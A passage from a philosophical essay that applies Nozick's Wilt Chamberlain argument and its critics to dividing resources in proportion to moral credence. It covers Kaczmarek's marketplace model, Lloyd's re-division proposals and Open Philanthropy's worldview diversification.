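That rescues premise 3, but it makes premise 2 harder to establish. To show that D2 came about by just steps, Nozick must now show not only that nobody cheated but also that each payment gave Chamberlain full title to the quarter, free of any tax or later claim. The payments were informed and voluntary, which helps, but a fan can pass on only the rights she has. Nagel, Scanlon and Ryan asked whether she had full ownership.

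### Small transactions that add up

Mack defends the example by posing a dilemma for anyone who holds a patterned principle. If she says that D2 is unjust because of how people reached it, she is judging by history and has abandoned her own principle. If she says that D2 is unjust because it doesn't fit the pattern, she must accept that a million harmless transactions produced an injustice, which Mack finds hard to believe.

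Barnes (2016), in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux?*, replies that the injustice may lie in the consequences. Like Nagel, he thinks of principles of justice as rules for whole societies over long periods. One rich basketball player hurts nobody, but thousands of similar fortunes, in every trade and over several generations, could produce extreme inequality and harm people who took no part in the transactions. Similarly, one household that waters its garden in a drought does no damage, but if the whole town does so, the reservoir may run dry.

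Mack doubted whether the overall side effects of such fortunes would be bad. Barnes answers that this is an empirical question and that Mack gave no evidence. He concludes that philosophers can't settle the dispute by reasoning alone.

Lamont and Travis Rodgers defended Mack the following year in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* (Rodgers and Rodgers 2017). They argue that Nozick and Mack both allow for harmful consequences by limiting what owners may do. Nozick has his Lockean proviso, which he seems to apply to transfers as well as first acquisitions. Under Mack's "self-ownership proviso", people may not use their property in ways that severely disable others from using their own talents and energies in the world. Mack gives Hong Kong as an example of a place that does well by this test, because people's opportunities to use their abilities had grown enormously even though nobody could find unowned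 land to claim.

Rodgers and Rodgers also reject the charge that Mack had no evidence. Mack had cited two economic histories of the West in an earlier article, and Nozick had listed familiar reasons to expect that private property makes goods more plentiful. Rodgers and Rodgers argue only that Barnes overlooked this evidence. They do not claim to have settled whether a long series of Chamberlain-like transactions would breach either proviso.

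Their reply changes premise 3 so that a distribution people reach by just steps is just *unless* it leaves someone worse off than a proviso allows. Barnes can accept that and ask for a stricter limit. The baseline for Nozick's proviso is low, since it seems to be how people would live if nobody had taken natural resources out of common use. Someone could be far better off than that and still have very little say in a town that Chamberlain owns. Even so, a proviso differs from a pattern because it requires evidence that somebody has suffered a particular kind of harm, not just that people's shares don't match the approved formula.

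### Taxes that everyone can see coming

Rawls thought that Nozick had misunderstood how the difference principle would operate. Nozick's story suggests that officials would inspect everyone's holdings each week and move money around until the pattern returned. Rawls meant the principle to guide the design of a society's basic institutions, including its tax system. On this view, according to the encyclopedia, justice entitles Chamberlain to the lifetime income he can earn under those institutions, but he has no unconditional claim to the contents of the box. A 70% tax under that system would therefore take nothing he was entitled to keep.

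Rawls therefore denied that his theory involves "unannounced and unpredictable interferences" with what people expect and acquire. People earn money knowing that they must pay part of it in tax, just as a tenant signs a lease knowing that rent is due each month. This answers premise 6, because the tax defeats no right that the fan or Chamberlain had. It also makes the interference in premise 8 seem much less alarming.

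The encyclopedia adopts Mack's response that the rules would have to keep changing. Suppose a 70% tax does the most for the worst-off this year. Then a new industry emerges, tastes shift, or economists find a better way to tax savings, and an 80% tax would now do more. If the aim is still to do as much as possible for the worst-off, the government must raise the rate, and people who planned around the old one lose money they had counted on. Rawls himself wrote that adjustments to the basic structure "are always necessary".

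Mack concludes that such a theory entitles people to more than it can secure for them, because later calculations reclassify some of their just holdings as unjust. This can happen without any trade. Suppose two neighbours each start with $100 under a principle of equal shares. One spends $80 on parties, and the other spends nothing. They now have $20 and $100, so the saver must hand over $40 to restore equality, although she has received no money from anyone.

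Barnes doubts that the entitlement theory does any better. If justice required people to know the exact value of their future holdings, every theory would fail, because nobody knows what their house or their skills will be worth in ten years. Every theory could meet a weaker requirement that people have only a general description of those holdings. A libertarian can promise people whatever others freely choose to pay them, and a defender of a pattern can promise whatever share best fits the pattern.

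Rodgers and Rodgers think this confuses the value of a holding with the title to it. A woman may not know what her house will sell for, but under the entitlement theory she knows it will remain hers unless she does something to change that. Under a patterned principle, she may lose part of it because of what her neighbours do. They add that people in rich countries can make plans because their governments do not try to preserve a particular distribution.

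That last remark supports Rawls as well as Nozick. People can plan around a fixed tax rate, but it will not keep the distribution in an exact pattern. A government that adjusts the rate whenever the distribution drifts will keep closer to its pattern but make people's holdings less secure. So Rawls's answer is convincing to the extent that he is willing to leave the rules unchanged.

Some patterns avoid this difficulty because a single rule can maintain them forever. Suppose A and B had agreed to move one galaxy for every percentage point of support that either side loses. The rule would never need revision, even if support changed unexpectedly. Mack could still object that A does not know how many galaxies it will have in a century, but not that anyone had changed the terms.

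### How often would anyone have to interfere?

Premise 7 is that free people will upset the pattern. Nozick admitted that this may not be true of every pattern, since a very weak one might survive whatever people choose to do. He guessed that any pattern is either unstable in this way or one that the entitlement system would satisfy anyway, and he thought proving this as a theorem would be better than relying on examples.

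People might upset some patterned principles only occasionally. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss principles that call for redistribution only under certain conditions. For example, a society might require that nobody's income fall below $10,000. Each fan loses only a quarter, so going to a game would put hardly any of them below that line, and Chamberlain could keep the whole $250,000. In lecture notes from Pomona College, the lecturer likewise objects that most patterns would not obviously stop anyone from paying to watch basketball. Nozick's argument does not strictly require that they would, because, according to the encyclopedia, he claims that the *results* of the games are unjust under the patterned principle, even if it allows people to attend them.

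Credence-proportional division is at the other extreme. If A has 60% of the support and sells even one of its 60 galaxies to B, its share of the galaxies no longer matches its share of the support.

Nozick thought that people could maintain a pattern without compulsion only if everyone wanted the pattern more than anything else. They would also have to know which of their actions would disturb it, and to coordinate those actions with strangers far away.

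He found further support for premise 8 in a result by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose that a society wants to rank four possible outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, from best to worst. Maria has the right to decide between X and Y, and Paul has the right to decide between Z and W. Their preferences are:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | W | X | Y | Z |
| Paul | Y | Z | W | X |

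The society also ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. Maria and Paul both prefer W to X and Y to Z. Maria's right places X above Y, and Paul's right places Z above W. W therefore ranks above X, X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above W, which forms a cycle with no highest-ranked outcome.

Nozick concluded that rights should not be part of the ranking. They settle some matters beforehand, and society chooses among the remaining possibilities. If a woman has the right to live in either New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, society should not rank outcomes in which she lives in New York. Likewise, if titles are rights to dispose of holdings, any pattern must take as fixed what people have already done with theirs. But this again assumes that titles include a full right of disposal, so Sen's result can't help Nozick against critics who deny that assumption.

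The same dependence affects premise 9. Even Nozick's minimal state continually interferes with people by sending police after thieves. He had no objection to that, because thieves have no right to what they take. Continual interference is a serious wrong only if it stops people from doing what they have a right to do. Julian Sanchez (2011), who is sympathetic to Nozick, therefore thinks the complaint about continual intervention has little force without the argument that just steps lead to just results. Whether officials who restore the pattern are taking people's rightful property or collecting what they owe depends on whether that argument succeeds.

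### What survives the objections

Even supporters of high taxes have to accept part of Nozick's case. Rodgers and Rodgers point out that if Chamberlain may keep any of the extra money, then at least two different distributions are just: the one before the season and the one after he has paid his tax. At a 70% tax rate, he still has $75,000 more than he had under D1. Only someone who would take back the entire $250,000 can hold that D1 was the only just distribution, a view Rawls never held.

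The stronger conclusion that survives is that if the first division gives people full titles, and they then freely exchange or give away their holdings, a departure from the original pattern is not in itself a reason to take anything from anyone. A theory that requires the pattern to last must therefore assign people less than full titles at the start.

A full title, in this sense, has to include more than the right to use a thing. The holder may keep it indefinitely and pass it on whole, and no one else may claim part of it because shares have drifted from a formula. Limits that protect other people from harm, like the provisos, are compatible with this. The example does not show that the first titles must be full, and the result changes if they are not:

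| What the fans' first titles include | What Chamberlain keeps | Does taking the rest violate a title? |
|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | $250,000 | Yes, if anyone takes part of it because it upsets the pattern |
| Full ownership, until the state brings in a 70% tax after the season | $75,000 | Yes |
| Ownership subject to a 70% tax that everyone knew about | $75,000 | No |
| A right to use the money that they cannot pass on | Nothing | No, because he never acquired a title |

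In the division of the galaxies, then, much depends on what rights the A party received over its 60. If it received full titles, a later fall in its support gives B no better claim to 30 of them than the people who stayed at home had to Chamberlain's quarters. A has only kept what it was given, whereas Chamberlain upset the pattern by trading. If A received its galaxies on the understanding that shares would change with support, B can ask for the 30 without taking anything that belongs to A. If the agreement leaves the matter open, the Chamberlain example cannot settle it, because Nozick assumes full ownership from the start.

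## Shares proportional to credence, and how to revise them

Philosophers who divide resources by credence also speak of ownership, but their owners are imaginary, and models differ on what an owner may keep. Kaczmarek and colleagues call their model the Moral Marketplace Theory.

### A market of imaginary owners

The decision maker works out what to do in five steps:

1. She lists the theories in which she has some credence and imagines a representative for each. A representative ranks the possible uses of her resources exactly as its theory does.
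2. She gives each representative a share of the resources equal to her credence in its theory.
3. The representatives own their shares, and each may spend its share in any way open to her.
4. They may also make contracts with one another about how to spend. A representative signs only if it prefers the result to what would happen without a contract.
5. If they agree on a contract, she carries it out. If they don't, each representative spends its share as its theory recommends, and she divides her real money in the same way.

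In the case of Jane, who is torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens, the representatives never get past step 3. Suppose she has $1 million and a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours pills. On that theory, a dollar spent on pills does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup, and on the other theory the ratio is reversed. The pill representative starts with $600,000 and the soup representative with $400,000. The pill representative would like some of the soup money but has nothing to offer for it, because every dollar moved from soup to pills is a gain on one theory and an equally large loss on the other. They sign no contract, and Jane gives $600,000 to deworming and $400,000 to soup kitchens. The most popular rule in the field is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the credence-weighted average of how strongly each theory supports an act. On these figures, that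 rule would send the whole million to deworming.

Contracts matter when the representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create anyone. She can fund a fertility charity, a contraception charity or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to each, the two theories score the result as follows:

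- Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

Without a contract, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. Both scores are 0, the same as if Jane had burned the money. If both representatives pay for bed nets instead, both scores are 3. To choose among possible contracts, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the no-contract outcome. For bed nets the product is 3 × 3 = 9, and no other way of spending the money gives a larger one.

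Credence affects this calculation only through the starting shares, but it can still change the terms of a contract. If Jane had a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism, the no-contract outcome would score 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would lose less if bargaining failed, and so could demand more. The Nash solution then puts about 12% of the money into fertility and 88% into bed nets.

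The size of the stakes under a theory does not affect which contract is chosen. If someone multiplies every score on one theory by ten, every product also becomes ten times larger, so the same contract still has the largest product. A religion on which each donation saves souls from eternal damnation therefore starts with only the small share that matches Jane's credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as an advantage, because rules that add up expected value can let a theory with a tiny credence and enormous stakes determine the decision.

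They do not discuss what should happen when credences change. They come closest when they ask how much of the future a single model should cover. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt had described Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more than the killing, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters much more.

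If Jenny settles both questions in one model, the representatives can trade, so she lets the two die, as common-sense morality requires, and gives the money to extinction work, as utilitarianism requires. If she builds a separate model for each question, the representatives have nothing to trade, and each choice becomes a toss-up. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a model should cover every plan the person can now decide on. Jenny can easily decide both matters at once, though she couldn't settle the rest of her life this way.

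Jenny might change her mind when the contract has been only partly carried out. The utilitarian representative gave way on the killing in return for the donation. If Jenny lets the two die and then loses nearly all her confidence in utilitarianism, it is unclear whether the million dollars should still be donated as the contract requires.

### The dead hand of past beliefs

Lloyd had already taken up this problem in 2022. His representatives can make contracts about decisions years ahead. He uses a different rule for choosing among contracts, which he calls Position Maximin. It applies only to contracts that leave no representative worse off than having no contract, and that can't be improved for one representative without making another worse off. Each representative ranks these contracts, and the rule selects the one whose lowest placing in any ranking is highest. When two representatives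 want to move in opposite directions along a single line of contracts, the rule selects the midpoint.

His main example involves a risk. A decision maker has 100 units of some resource, which she must spend at once on goods G and H. There is a 20% chance that she will later receive another 100 units, which she would have to spend on goods I and J. She has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, which value a unit of each good as follows:

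| | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −16 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 2 | −6 | 1 |

Without a contract, Representative 1 spends its 50 units on G now and would spend any later units on I, while Representative 2 spends its 50 on H now and would spend any later units on J. The expected scores are 0 on Theory 1 and 100 on Theory 2. Representative 1 is mainly worried about J, which is extremely bad on its theory, so it offers to buy H now instead of G. In return, Representative 2 promises to spend 25.21 of its 50 later units on I if the extra money arrives. All 100 units then go to H now, and if there is a later budget, 75.21 units go to I and 24.79 to J.

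This contract in effect insures Representative 1, and it raises the expected scores to 35.71 and 114.71. Any amount of I between 64.71 and 85.71 would have left both sides at least as well off as no contract, and 75.21 is the midpoint of that range.

Suppose the extra 100 units do arrive. Under what Lloyd calls the Obvious Response, the decision maker keeps to the contract and buys 75.21 units of I. Under the Nonobvious Response, she asks what the representatives would have agreed at the start if they had known the money was coming. Representative 2's expected loss from the same promise would then have been five times as large, because it would certainly have had to keep it. It would therefore have promised much less in exchange for the same 50 units of H. The acceptable amounts of I now run from 52.94 to 57.14, so the decision maker should buy the midpoint, 55.04 units of I, and 44.96 of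 J.

Lloyd prefers the Nonobvious Response. He thinks it inappropriate for Theory 1 to benefit from the decision maker's having once had incomplete evidence, since the "dead hand" of past evidence should not govern her any more than that of past credences. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he warns more generally that a theory in which someone has little credence might receive a large concession that applies only if some unlikely event occurs. If the event does occur, she will be bound to act on a theory that she mostly rejects.

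Between people, the Nonobvious Response would be unacceptable. An insurer could reject every claim for a burned house by saying that it would never have sold the policy at that price if it had known about the fire, and nobody would buy insurance on those terms. Lloyd can reply that his representatives are parts of a calculation and lose nothing when the decision maker recalculates, though whether re-division can wrong them needs a separate argument. Even so, the decision maker gave up all of G at the first stage because of a promise worth 25.21 units of I, and the promise turned out to be worth 5.04 units.

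Lloyd then applies the same reasoning to moral belief. Suppose that one representative hands over resources now in return for resources later, and that much of the decision maker's credence then moves from its theory to a new one. He thinks that its rights under the contract should shrink, because someone who has largely repudiated a theory should not let it keep an extensive influence over what she does. To work out how far they shrink, she models every decision that she has faced so far, up to the present one, under four conditions:

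- (i) In each of those decisions, a representative's starting share matches her credence in its theory *now*, whatever it was at the time.
- (ii) The representatives have the evidence that is available now.
- (iii) As before, they may spend their shares in any way open to her and make contracts, including contracts about later decisions.
- (iv) They believe that any contract about decisions still to come will be strictly enforced.

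She should then do whatever the representatives do at the present stage of this imaginary history. At her next decision, she discards the model and builds another.

Under condition (iv), the representatives believe something that the decision maker knows may be false. They trade as if every promise were safe, while she is ready to revise the promises whenever her credences change. Lloyd sees no inconsistency, because the belief belongs to a model that goes out of date. The condition is useful because without it no representative would give up anything today for a promise about tomorrow. But it means that the representatives accept too little for what they give up whenever her credences are likely to change. A representative whose theory is losing credence would do better to demand its side of the trade immediately.

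Another of Lloyd's examples shows that the four conditions do not simply cancel old contracts. A decision maker has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have 100 more to spend later on E or F. Each unit spent on D, E and F scores 10, 2 and 1 under Theory 1, and 1, 2 and 10 under Theory 2. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory and no contract, the total score is 750 under both. If the representatives agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, the total is 1,100 under both. Representative 2 gives up its share of the present budget in return for the whole of the later one.

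Lloyd assumes that credence stays the same in this example, but suppose that credence in Theory 2 falls to 0.2 before the later budget arrives. The old contract would still put all 100 units into F. Dividing the later budget without regard to the past would put only 20 units into F. Under Lloyd's conditions, the decision maker reworks the whole bargain with starting shares of 80 and 20, and the rule then selects 66.25 units of F and 33.75 of E. Representative 2 still gets credit for having given way earlier, but less than it bargained for, so the past constrains the later division less than the phrase "dead hand" suggests.

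### Why re-division gives moral inquiry a point

Disliking control by the past would not persuade someone who values keeping to plans. Lloyd could draw a stronger argument from his discussion of moral information. He imagines a choice among three goods, X, Y and Z, with 100 units to spend and a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. Under Theory 1, a unit of X, Y and Z scores 10, 9 and −10 respectively. Under Theory 2, the scores are −10, 9 and 10. The representatives agree to buy only Y, which scores 900 in total under each theory.

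Before spending anything, the decision maker can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which theory is true. The fee lowers the score on each theory by *w*. If the oracle endorses Theory 1, credence in it rises to 1, and Representative 1 receives all 100 units and spends them on X for a score of 1,000 − *w*. The same holds for Theory 2 and Z. Each representative is certain that its own theory is true, so each expects the oracle to endorse that theory and favours paying any fee below 100.

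If shares were fixed, the oracle would be useless. Suppose she announced that Theory 1 was true, but Representative 2 kept its 50 units. The two representatives would make the same contract as before and buy 100 units of Y. The decision maker would pay to learn that X was better and then buy Y anyway. Moral inquiry can guide how people use resources only if some of those resources can be reallocated in response to its results.

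The argument depends on how confident the representatives are. If each thought it had only an even chance of winning, it would compare 900 for certain with a half chance of 1,000 and a half chance of −1,000, which averages 0, and would refuse to consult the oracle even if doing so were free. Lloyd considered this version on the forum and rejected it because a representative is by definition certain of its theory. When a commenter wondered whether the oracle would have to change the representatives' minds, Lloyd answered that they could all stay as certain as before, though only one of them would continue to receive resources.

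That makes the model consistent, but it also makes the representatives poor judges of their own interests. In a division between real parties, members of the A party might well expect opinion to shift against them. They would then have good reason to reject a rule that reallocates galaxies whenever opinion changes, even if they agreed that people ought to keep learning.

### Savers and spenders

So far, the representatives have had to spend each budget as it arrives. If they can save, making shares follow present credence has another drawback. A commenter on Lloyd's Effective Altruism Forum summary of his paper objected that this would be unfair to theories whose representatives invest more than others, because savers would have to hand over part of their wealth to spenders.

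Suppose theories A and B start with 60 and 40 units. A's representative invests, and its 60 units grow to 90. B's representative spends more than it earns, and its 40 units fall to 20. There are now 110 units. Even if the decision maker's credence in A has stayed at 0.6, a rule that keeps shares strictly proportional to credence assigns A only 60% of 110, or 66 units, so A must give 24 units to B.

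If the representatives foresee this, they have less reason to save. A keeps only 60% of whatever it saves, so an investment must grow by two-thirds before A breaks even. B keeps 40%, so its investments must grow by 150%. The commenter pointed out that the representatives could agree to save together, much as herders can agree to limit grazing on common land, but those who care more about the future would still end up subsidising the others.

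Yet the commenter did not want savers to keep everything either. If a theory loses almost all its support, it seems wrong to take back only its original share and leave it with the profits. The comment therefore considers several rules for adjusting shares after credences change. Suppose that credence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so that credence in B rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Two of the commenter's rules fall between fixed titles and strict tracking:

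| Rule | A's units | B's units | If credence in A had stayed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed titles | 90 | 20 | 90 and 20 |
| Multiply each share by the relative change in credence | 61.9 | 48.1 | 90 and 20 |
| Add the absolute change in credence to each share | 57 | 53 | 90 and 20 |
| Shares follow present credence | 33 | 77 | 66 and 44 |

**Multiplying.** Credence in A has halved, so the decision maker multiplies A's 90 units by 0.5 and gets 45. Credence in B is 1.75 times what it was, so B's 20 units become 35. These add up to 80, but there are 110 units to divide, so she multiplies both figures by 110/80. A ends with about 61.9 units and B with about 48.1.

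This rule has a rationale that the comment does not mention. Suppose the decision maker had always had a credence of 0.3 in A. A would have started with 30 units and B with 70. If A's investments had grown by half and B had run down half its holding, A would now have 45 units and B would have 35, the same amounts the rule gives. In general, if a theory starts with a share *c* and its holding changes by a factor *g*, it now has *c* × *g*. Multiplying by the new credence *c′* and dividing by the old one, *c*, leaves *c′* × *g*, which is what the theory would have had if the new credence had applied from the start. Revising the holdings in this way is very close to what Lloyd asks the decision maker to do.

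The match is exact only if growth rates do not depend on the size of the holding. Suppose A's investment was a factory that nobody could build for less than 50 units. With 30 units, A could not have built it, and its holding might have stayed at 30. The rerun would then give 30 and 35, which scale up to 50.8 and 59.2. The simple multiplication would therefore give A too much, and to do the rerun instead, the decision maker would have to know a good deal about what A could have done with less money.

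The imaginary history also contains less wealth than actually exists. In the rerun, the two representatives have only 80 units between them, because the spender held more of the wealth. The other 30 units exist only because A held more than today's credences would have given it. The rule divides this surplus in the same proportion as everything else. Someone more sympathetic to savers might leave all 30 with A, giving A 75 units and B 35. B, however, could point out that it would have spent 35 units on its projects in the rerun but has actually spent only 20, and that the rule does not compensate it for the difference.

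The commenter's own worry was about third parties. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and hold 80, 20 and 20 units. Credence in the first then rises to 0.6, credence in the second falls to 0.2, and credence in the third stays the same. Multiplying each holding by the ratio of new credence to old gives 120, 10 and 20, a total of 150. Only 120 units exist, so every figure shrinks by a fifth, and the third theory drops from 20 units to 16 even though its credence has not changed. The rerun explains the loss, since a larger share for the successful investor would have produced a larger total, but the loss still looks odd.

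Under the adding rule, only theories whose credence changes gain or lose resources. Credence in A has fallen by 0.3, so A gives up 30% of all the resources, or 33 of the 110 units. This leaves A with 57 units and B with 53. The calculation is easy to follow and needs no scaling, but it ignores how many units a theory holds. If credence in B had instead fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, B would have owed 22 units when it had only 20. It would have been in debt even though the decision maker still thought there was a one in five chance that B was true. Multiplication would have left B with about 8.5 units.

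Multiplication also handles debts badly. If a theory's representative owes 10 units and the theory's credence doubles, the representative would, on a literal reading, owe 20 before any scaling, so a gain in credence would increase the debt. The commenter suggested patches, such as stopping the losses at zero and averaging the results of the two rules, but called them ad hoc.

Another proposal was to let the representatives vote on a rule in advance. Those representing popular theories might choose a rule that favoured their own, so all the representatives could vote as if they did not know how much credence or wealth each theory had. This resembles Rawls's "veil of ignorance". It would give the decision maker a way to choose a rule for re-division, but the representatives would still need reasons to prefer one rule to another.

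The comment ends with some conditions that any good rule should meet. A theory should not lose resources if credence in it has not fallen. A representative should not be able to run up debts and pass them to others when its theory becomes less credible. A theory with positive wealth that still has some credence should not lose everything. Small changes in credence should produce small transfers, and a theory that loses nearly all its credence should give up nearly all its resources. Strict tracking fails the first condition, as the transfer of 24 units shows. Multiplication also fails it when there are three theories, and addition can leave a credible theory with nothing. Fixed titles fail the conditions about transfers because no resources move.

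The rules also differ if doubt is temporary. Suppose credence in A falls to 0.3 and returns to 0.6 a week later, before either theory has spent or earned anything. Under multiplication or addition, A goes back to 90 units and B to 20. Under strict tracking, they end with 66 and 44, and A permanently loses its savings. For a single decision maker who wants to respond to new arguments without penalising saving, multiplication seems the best starting point when there are only two theories. It gives the theory that saved credit for its choices, and takes away the part of its wealth that came from credence the decision maker no longer has.

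It is unclear whether Lloyd would accept it. Condition (i) gives each representative a proportional share of "the decision maker's resources" in every past decision. If those resources include everything she has at the time, savings are pooled and divided again at each decision, and the result is strict tracking. If they include only what is newly available, the representatives carry their savings forward through the imaginary history, and the result is close to multiplication. His examples with the risky second budget and with D, E and F do not settle the matter, because in both the decision maker has to spend the first budget immediately. His summary, that she should act as if she had always had her present beliefs, fits the second reading but does not settle the matter either.

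### Worldview diversification in philanthropy

Open Philanthropy has had to make such divisions with real money. It grew out of the GiveWell Labs project and now operates as Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Karnofsky's early post *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012).

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why the organisation did not base all its giving on its best guess. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It can include moral and factual opinions and views about how to handle uncertainty.

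He illustrated the difficulty with chickens. The organisation estimated that campaigns to persuade companies to stop caging hens spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Saving a year of human life with malaria nets cost about $100. So if a hen year matters as much as a human year, the campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. They still did 100 times as much good if a human year matters 100 times as much, but none if hens do not matter morally.

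With gaps this large, anyone who measures all grants on one scale will nearly always favour one kind of giving over everything else. Open Philanthropy later argued against a common scale partly because it would probably have put all the organisation's resources behind a single worldview. Such a scale would also make giving very sensitive to changes of mind. A donor who came to doubt that hens matter might suddenly move her entire budget from hens to people, then move it back if her doubts faded.

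Karnofsky's main argument for spreading the money relied on diminishing returns. He guessed that in some fields, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. A funder might have enough money to support one of ten worldviews at ten times the basic level, or all ten at the basic level, where one worldview is five times as good as each of the others. If basic funding for an ordinary worldview does 1 unit of good, putting everything into the best one does 2 × 5 = 10 units. Spreading the money does 5 + 9 = 14 units, with 5 from the best worldview and 9 from the rest. This argument requires the worldviews to be roughly comparable in value, and Karnofsky doubted that people could always compare them.

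He therefore offered another argument, which treats worldviews as if they belonged to different people. Before learning who would be rich, these people might agree that anyone who ended up far richer than the others should put some of the money into everyone's most important causes. On the same guess about returns, the rich person's own cause would achieve about half as much as it could have, while the other causes would gain enormously. This agreement resembles the contracts between representatives, but the parties make it before they have any shares.

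Neither argument implies that shares should be proportional to credence. If returns diminish quickly, a worldview with a credence of 0.5 might need no more money than one with a credence of 0.2. Karnofsky used "diversification" to mean putting "significant resources" behind each worldview that the organisation found highly plausible, and said explicitly that it did not mean any particular split, such as an equal one.

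*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2018) made the plan more definite. It proposed dividing the capital into "buckets", each following a different worldview. One might aim to improve the long-run future, for example, while another focused on people alive today and a third also gave significant weight to animals. The size of a bucket would depend on the organisation's credence in the worldview, the "total value at stake" according to that worldview, and possible "fairness agreements" between worldviews. Under the Moral Marketplace Theory, by contrast, a theory's share does not increase with the value at stake according to that theory.

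In a 2016 post, Karnofsky wrote that ten years later some worldview might look much stronger than the rest, and that it might not be the one the organisation favoured in 2016. He prepared for this by hiring staff and building expertise in many fields, so that the organisation could quickly expand its work in whichever field looked best. This addresses a practical problem that the formal models leave out. A decision maker can move a billion dollars between buckets in an afternoon, but may need years to find and train people who know how to spend it well.

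In a review of its work in 2018, Open Philanthropy also made it a priority for the following year to set up a "worldview investigations" function, whose staff would document the debatable views behind its choice of causes and invite people inside and outside the organisation to argue about them. As long as the buckets are only plans for money it has not yet granted, the organisation can respond to a good argument by changing each bucket's percentage, and no charity has to return a grant.

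## Whether the Chamberlain argument protects shares held by moral theories

Trades between representatives can upset a credence-based split much as Chamberlain's fans upset an equal one. Lloyd gives the example of Kathleen, who has to plan both her career and her donations. On one theory, the world most needs her to give money to global health, while on the other it most needs her to do climate research. Suppose she has 40 working years ahead of her, and credences of 0.6 in the health theory and 0.4 in the climate theory. The health representative starts with 24 years and 60% of her savings, and the climate representative has the rest. The climate representative might then offer all its savings and future wages for ten more years of her work. If the health representative accepts, Kathleen spends 26 years on climate research and 14 in a well-paid software job, and gives every spare dollar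 to global health.

The climate theory now directs none of Kathleen's giving, although her credence in it is still 0.4. To restore a 60–40 split of the money, she would have to undo a trade that both representatives wanted. Nozick's complaint about patterns seems to fit this case well, but it is less clear that it fits a case in which she changes her mind.

### The argument rewritten

Little published work applies Nozick's example to moral uncertainty. The version below is a reconstruction, which neither Nozick nor Lloyd put forward, and so are the objections to it:

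1. The decision maker's first split between the theories was appropriate.
2. The representatives changed the split only through trades that each of them accepted.
3. Any split that they reach from an appropriate one through such trades is also appropriate.
4. She may not undo an appropriate split.

If all four steps hold, she may not take anything back from A's representative when she loses confidence in A.

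Lloyd tentatively adopts a technical meaning of "appropriate" suggested by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. In this sense, an act is appropriate if it would be rational for a morally conscientious person, someone who cares about doing right and cares more about serious wrongs than minor ones. What is rational for her depends on what she believes at the time. For example, a doctor may be right to prescribe a drug that fits the symptoms, but wrong to continue it after a blood test points to another disease. So even if the first split was appropriate when the person made it, as step 1 requires, it may not remain appropriate once her beliefs change.

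Step 2 is harder to establish here than it was for the fans. Chamberlain and his fans agreed on a quarter per ticket, though many other prices would have suited both sides. Kathleen's representatives agree to nothing, because they do not exist. Several contracts might leave both of them better off, and Lloyd selects one with a rule, Position Maximin, that he calls only "one promising option". The Nash bargaining solution might give eight years of work instead of ten. If Kathleen switched rules, she would be replacing a calculation without overriding anybody's choice.

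Step 3 holds only while her beliefs stay the same. In Nozick's comparison with a proof, losing confidence in A is like giving up a premise. The later steps are still valid, but they no longer support the conclusion. Whatever A's representative acquired with its original share therefore loses its justification too.

The last step is the weakest, because an unjust act wrongs somebody, whereas an inappropriate one may only be foolish or unconscientious. Lloyd himself writes that if the decision maker ignores a contract between her representatives, people can reproach her for acting inappropriately, but there is a sense in which the representative who lost out still "gets what she paid for", because that representative determined what it was appropriate to do. Nobody would say this to a basketball fan who found a stranger in his seat, because the fan bought the seat itself. The representative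 bought a say in a verdict about how the decision maker should act. When the decision maker's credences change, she needs a new verdict, and the earlier purchase gives the representative no say in it.

### Trade moves the holdings, updating moves the target

Holdings can stop matching credences either because trade changes the holdings or because updating changes the credences. The Chamberlain example involves only trade, since the reader's favourite pattern stays the same throughout the season.

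Nozick's story would have to change to include anything like updating. Suppose a reader chooses equal shares as D1 and then decides after the season that shares should have followed need all along. Nozick cannot tell her that Chamberlain's $250,000 came by just steps from a just start, because she no longer thinks the start was just. She might be wrong, but the example gives her no reason to think so.

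A loan shows the difference between the two disturbances. Suppose that a decision maker receives 100 units this year and 100 next year, and has to spend each year's units within the year. Her credence is 0.6 in moral theory A and 0.4 in moral theory B, so A's representative starts with 60 units a year and B's with 40. B's representative has an urgent project, while A's would rather spend later, so A's representative gives B's 10 units now in return for 10 next year.

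If her credences stay the same, A and B spend 50 units each this year, then 70 and 30 next year. Neither year fits the 60–40 pattern, although the two-year totals of 120 and 80 do. If she insisted on the pattern every year, she would have to forbid the loan. If she noticed the loan too late, she would have to stop B from repaying it, and A would end up with 110 units instead of 120 because it had helped B. Nozick's argument is persuasive here because her credences have not changed, so they give her no reason to stop B from repaying.

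Now suppose that her credence in A collapses to 0.1 before B repays. She could divide next year's units in several ways:

| Next year's rule | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old shares, and B repays | 70 | 30 |
| Use the new shares, and B repays | 20 | 80 |
| Use the new shares, and cancel the loan | 10 | 90 |

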